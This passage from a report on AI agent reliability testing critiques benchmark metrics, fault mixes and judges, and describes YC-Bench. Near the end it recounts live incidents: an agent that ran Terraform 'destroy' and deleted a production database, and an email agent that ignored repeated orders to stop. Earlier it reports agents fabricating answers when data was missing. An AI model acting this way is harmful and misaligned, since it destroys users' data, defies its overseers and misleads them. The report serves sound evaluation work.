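- The variance amplification factor divides the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. For example, an agent repairing a slow database query gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.
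- The meltdown onset point is the first step at which the agent's choice of tools appears to become disordered.

With the simpler harness, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that take at least two hours. The partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where a job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need just four to eight tool calls. Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks (76% and 75%) but scored 34% and 55% on the longest.

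The variance factor adds little to these averages. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, and those two rates alone give a factor of 1.26, which matches the paper's figure. A high factor mostly reflects that strong models start near 100% on shorter tasks, so their success rates can fall towards 50% on longer ones, though Khanal and colleagues call it a sign of capability.

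A more serious problem is that the meltdown measure can flag ordinary work and miss an agent stuck in a loop. It flags a run when the entropy of the last five tool calls, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, rises above 1.711, where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52, but five calls to four tools give 1.92, so the measure can flag an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests. An agent that repeats one failing call forever has an entropy of zero and is never flagged. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, 19% and 13%, despite being among the best models. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that went wrong, but it may only mean that these models used a wider variety of tools.

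### How test conditions differ from use

An agent's test score can depend on the mix of faults in the test. In Gupta's medium setting, 70% of the weight goes to faults that a retry can clear, but permanent faults make up 91% of the mix that Iannillo and colleagues drew from users' reports. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated answers in 38% of runs with missing data and 6% of runs with a locked database. If nine tenths of an office's faults were locked databases and the rest were missing data, those rates would imply fabrication in about 9% of faulty runs. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 35%. A company that logs its own tool failures can use their actual frequencies in this calculation, but it still has to assume that agents react to each fault as they did in the test.

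Test tasks are often simpler than real ones. One ReliabilityBench task is to book a meeting called "Review" for nine o'clock in an empty calendar, whereas a real calendar has clashes and other people's edits. The benchmark's scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls, and with one of the two harnesses the agents completed all of them when there were no faults.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking of models. On the longer web research tasks in the study by Khanal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B solved 68% and Mistral Small 3.2 solved 46%. On the longer software tasks, Llama solved 12% and Mistral solved 70%. A company that mostly needs web research should prefer Llama, even though Mistral did better overall.

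Judges can disagree about the same runs. For SSCBench, He and colleagues tested a language-model judge on 120 runs that people had already labelled. Given only the transcript, the tool descriptions and the task rules, the judge found 56% of the runs in which an agent had relied on false information. When it also received a description of the fault and the evidence against it, it found 83%. But with this extra information, it also reported reliance in 16 of the 20 faulty runs it judged in which the agent had not relied on the false information. It made that mistake in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault, so it was probably reacting more to the presence of the fault than to what the agent did. Scoring by program also involves judgement, as with SWE-Shift's rule that an agent must look at the changed state before its first edit.

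Published rates also go out of date within months. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in a test of simulated businesses in April 2026, and by October SWE-Shift was testing Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some results don't depend on the model and will hold for future agents, such as Li's proof that no lookup can distinguish a delayed request from a lost one. For most other results, a company should rerun the test with the model and harness it uses.

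Rerunning tests can also introduce errors. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. The missing long runs inflated the models' apparent success by up to 15%.

### When the agent causes its own trouble

In most of these tests, the researchers decide what goes wrong and when. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), more of that depends on the agent's decisions. The agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and decides when to advance the clock. Every completed job raises the salaries of the people who worked on it, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment.

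About a third of the clients offer jobs that pay well but grow to at least three times the stated amount of work after the agent accepts them. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failed jobs. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it has to write down anything it will need after that.

The researchers ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven models ended below their starting capital on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

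Some agents worked out what to do and then didn't do it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule at turn 7 to take one job at a time. At turn 8, it accepted four without inspecting them. Later, its notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money and then, with six days of funds left, took a job from a client whose jobs had always failed. Even Opus once accepted work from a client it had blacklisted. A test that injects a false value into otherwise good notes would miss these failures, because the notes were often right and the agent ignored them.

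In YC-Bench, He, Jain and colleagues found that use of notes was the strongest predictor of success. But Khanal and colleagues found that giving agents a notepad never clearly helped on longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. The difference probably comes from the harness. Notes are the only memory beyond 20 turns in YC-Bench, whereas Khanal and colleagues' agents still had their conversation history and had to use extra steps and context for notes. Even in YC-Bench, taking notes wasn't enough to succeed, since Sonnet wrote them more often than GLM-5 and lost money.

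The simulation still leaves out much of what a company faces. The agent can't hire or fire anyone, no random events occur, and the tools report workloads and productivity as exact numbers. Three runs per model also give only a rough average, and Opus made $750,000 in one run, far below its mean. The results are better evidence of how agents go wrong over a simulated year than of how much money they would make running a real company.

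### Three failures in live systems

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the database of an online course platform. The engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. That file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build a second copy.

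Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates, then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the real platform. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. The command deleted two and a half years of student work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a remaining snapshot and restored the database about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev accepts the blame for letting the agent run such commands, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

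SWE-Shift's scenarios with stale evidence come closest to testing for this. No system achieved paired success on them, so a similar test might well have exposed the weakness. A closer test would replace the state file with an old one during a cleanup and check whether the agent lists what it is about to delete.

In the second incident, OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, which inspired the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue writes that her instruction to wait for approval had worked well on a "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It then carried on despite repeated orders to stop, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records.

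Yue had in effect tested her agent, but with too little email to trigger the failure. The experiment by Wang and colleagues forces a compaction, so it would have revealed the lost instruction, but it doesn't test whether an agent obeys an order to stop. Zou and colleagues interrupted agents partway through a task, but only to change the request.

The third case involves a person acting on an agent's advice. In March, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, which the Financial Times had linked to the company's AI initiatives. Amazon disputes that account and says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, which had inferred inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer followed the advice, and Amazon says its own systems let the mistake spread too far. Tests with outdated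 notes, such as *STALE*, might show that a tool relies on outdated pages, but not whether an engineer would follow its advice or how far the damage would spread.

An agent could have a good average score and still fail in any of these ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures do little harm while a few are catastrophic, and rare failures take many runs to detect. An agent that destroys data in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test runs without destroying any. Those runs would also have to include situations like Grigorev's, where the agent has wrong information and can run a destructive command.

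Incidents can't replace controlled tests, though. Three reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar jobs ended well. They also leave the cause uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply on X, saying she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one. Nobody can rerun that evening with only the compaction removed, whereas Wang and colleagues could vary one thing at a time, for example by repeating the rule after compaction.

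A company can sometimes run a controlled comparison on real work. Meta did this by turning on Wink, its system for correcting coding agents, for half of its live traffic. The measured benefit was much smaller than expected from Wink's recovery rates. This approach suits faults that are common and easy to undo. For a command that can delete a database, a company should run the comparison in a copy of the live system, with realistic data and the same permissions.
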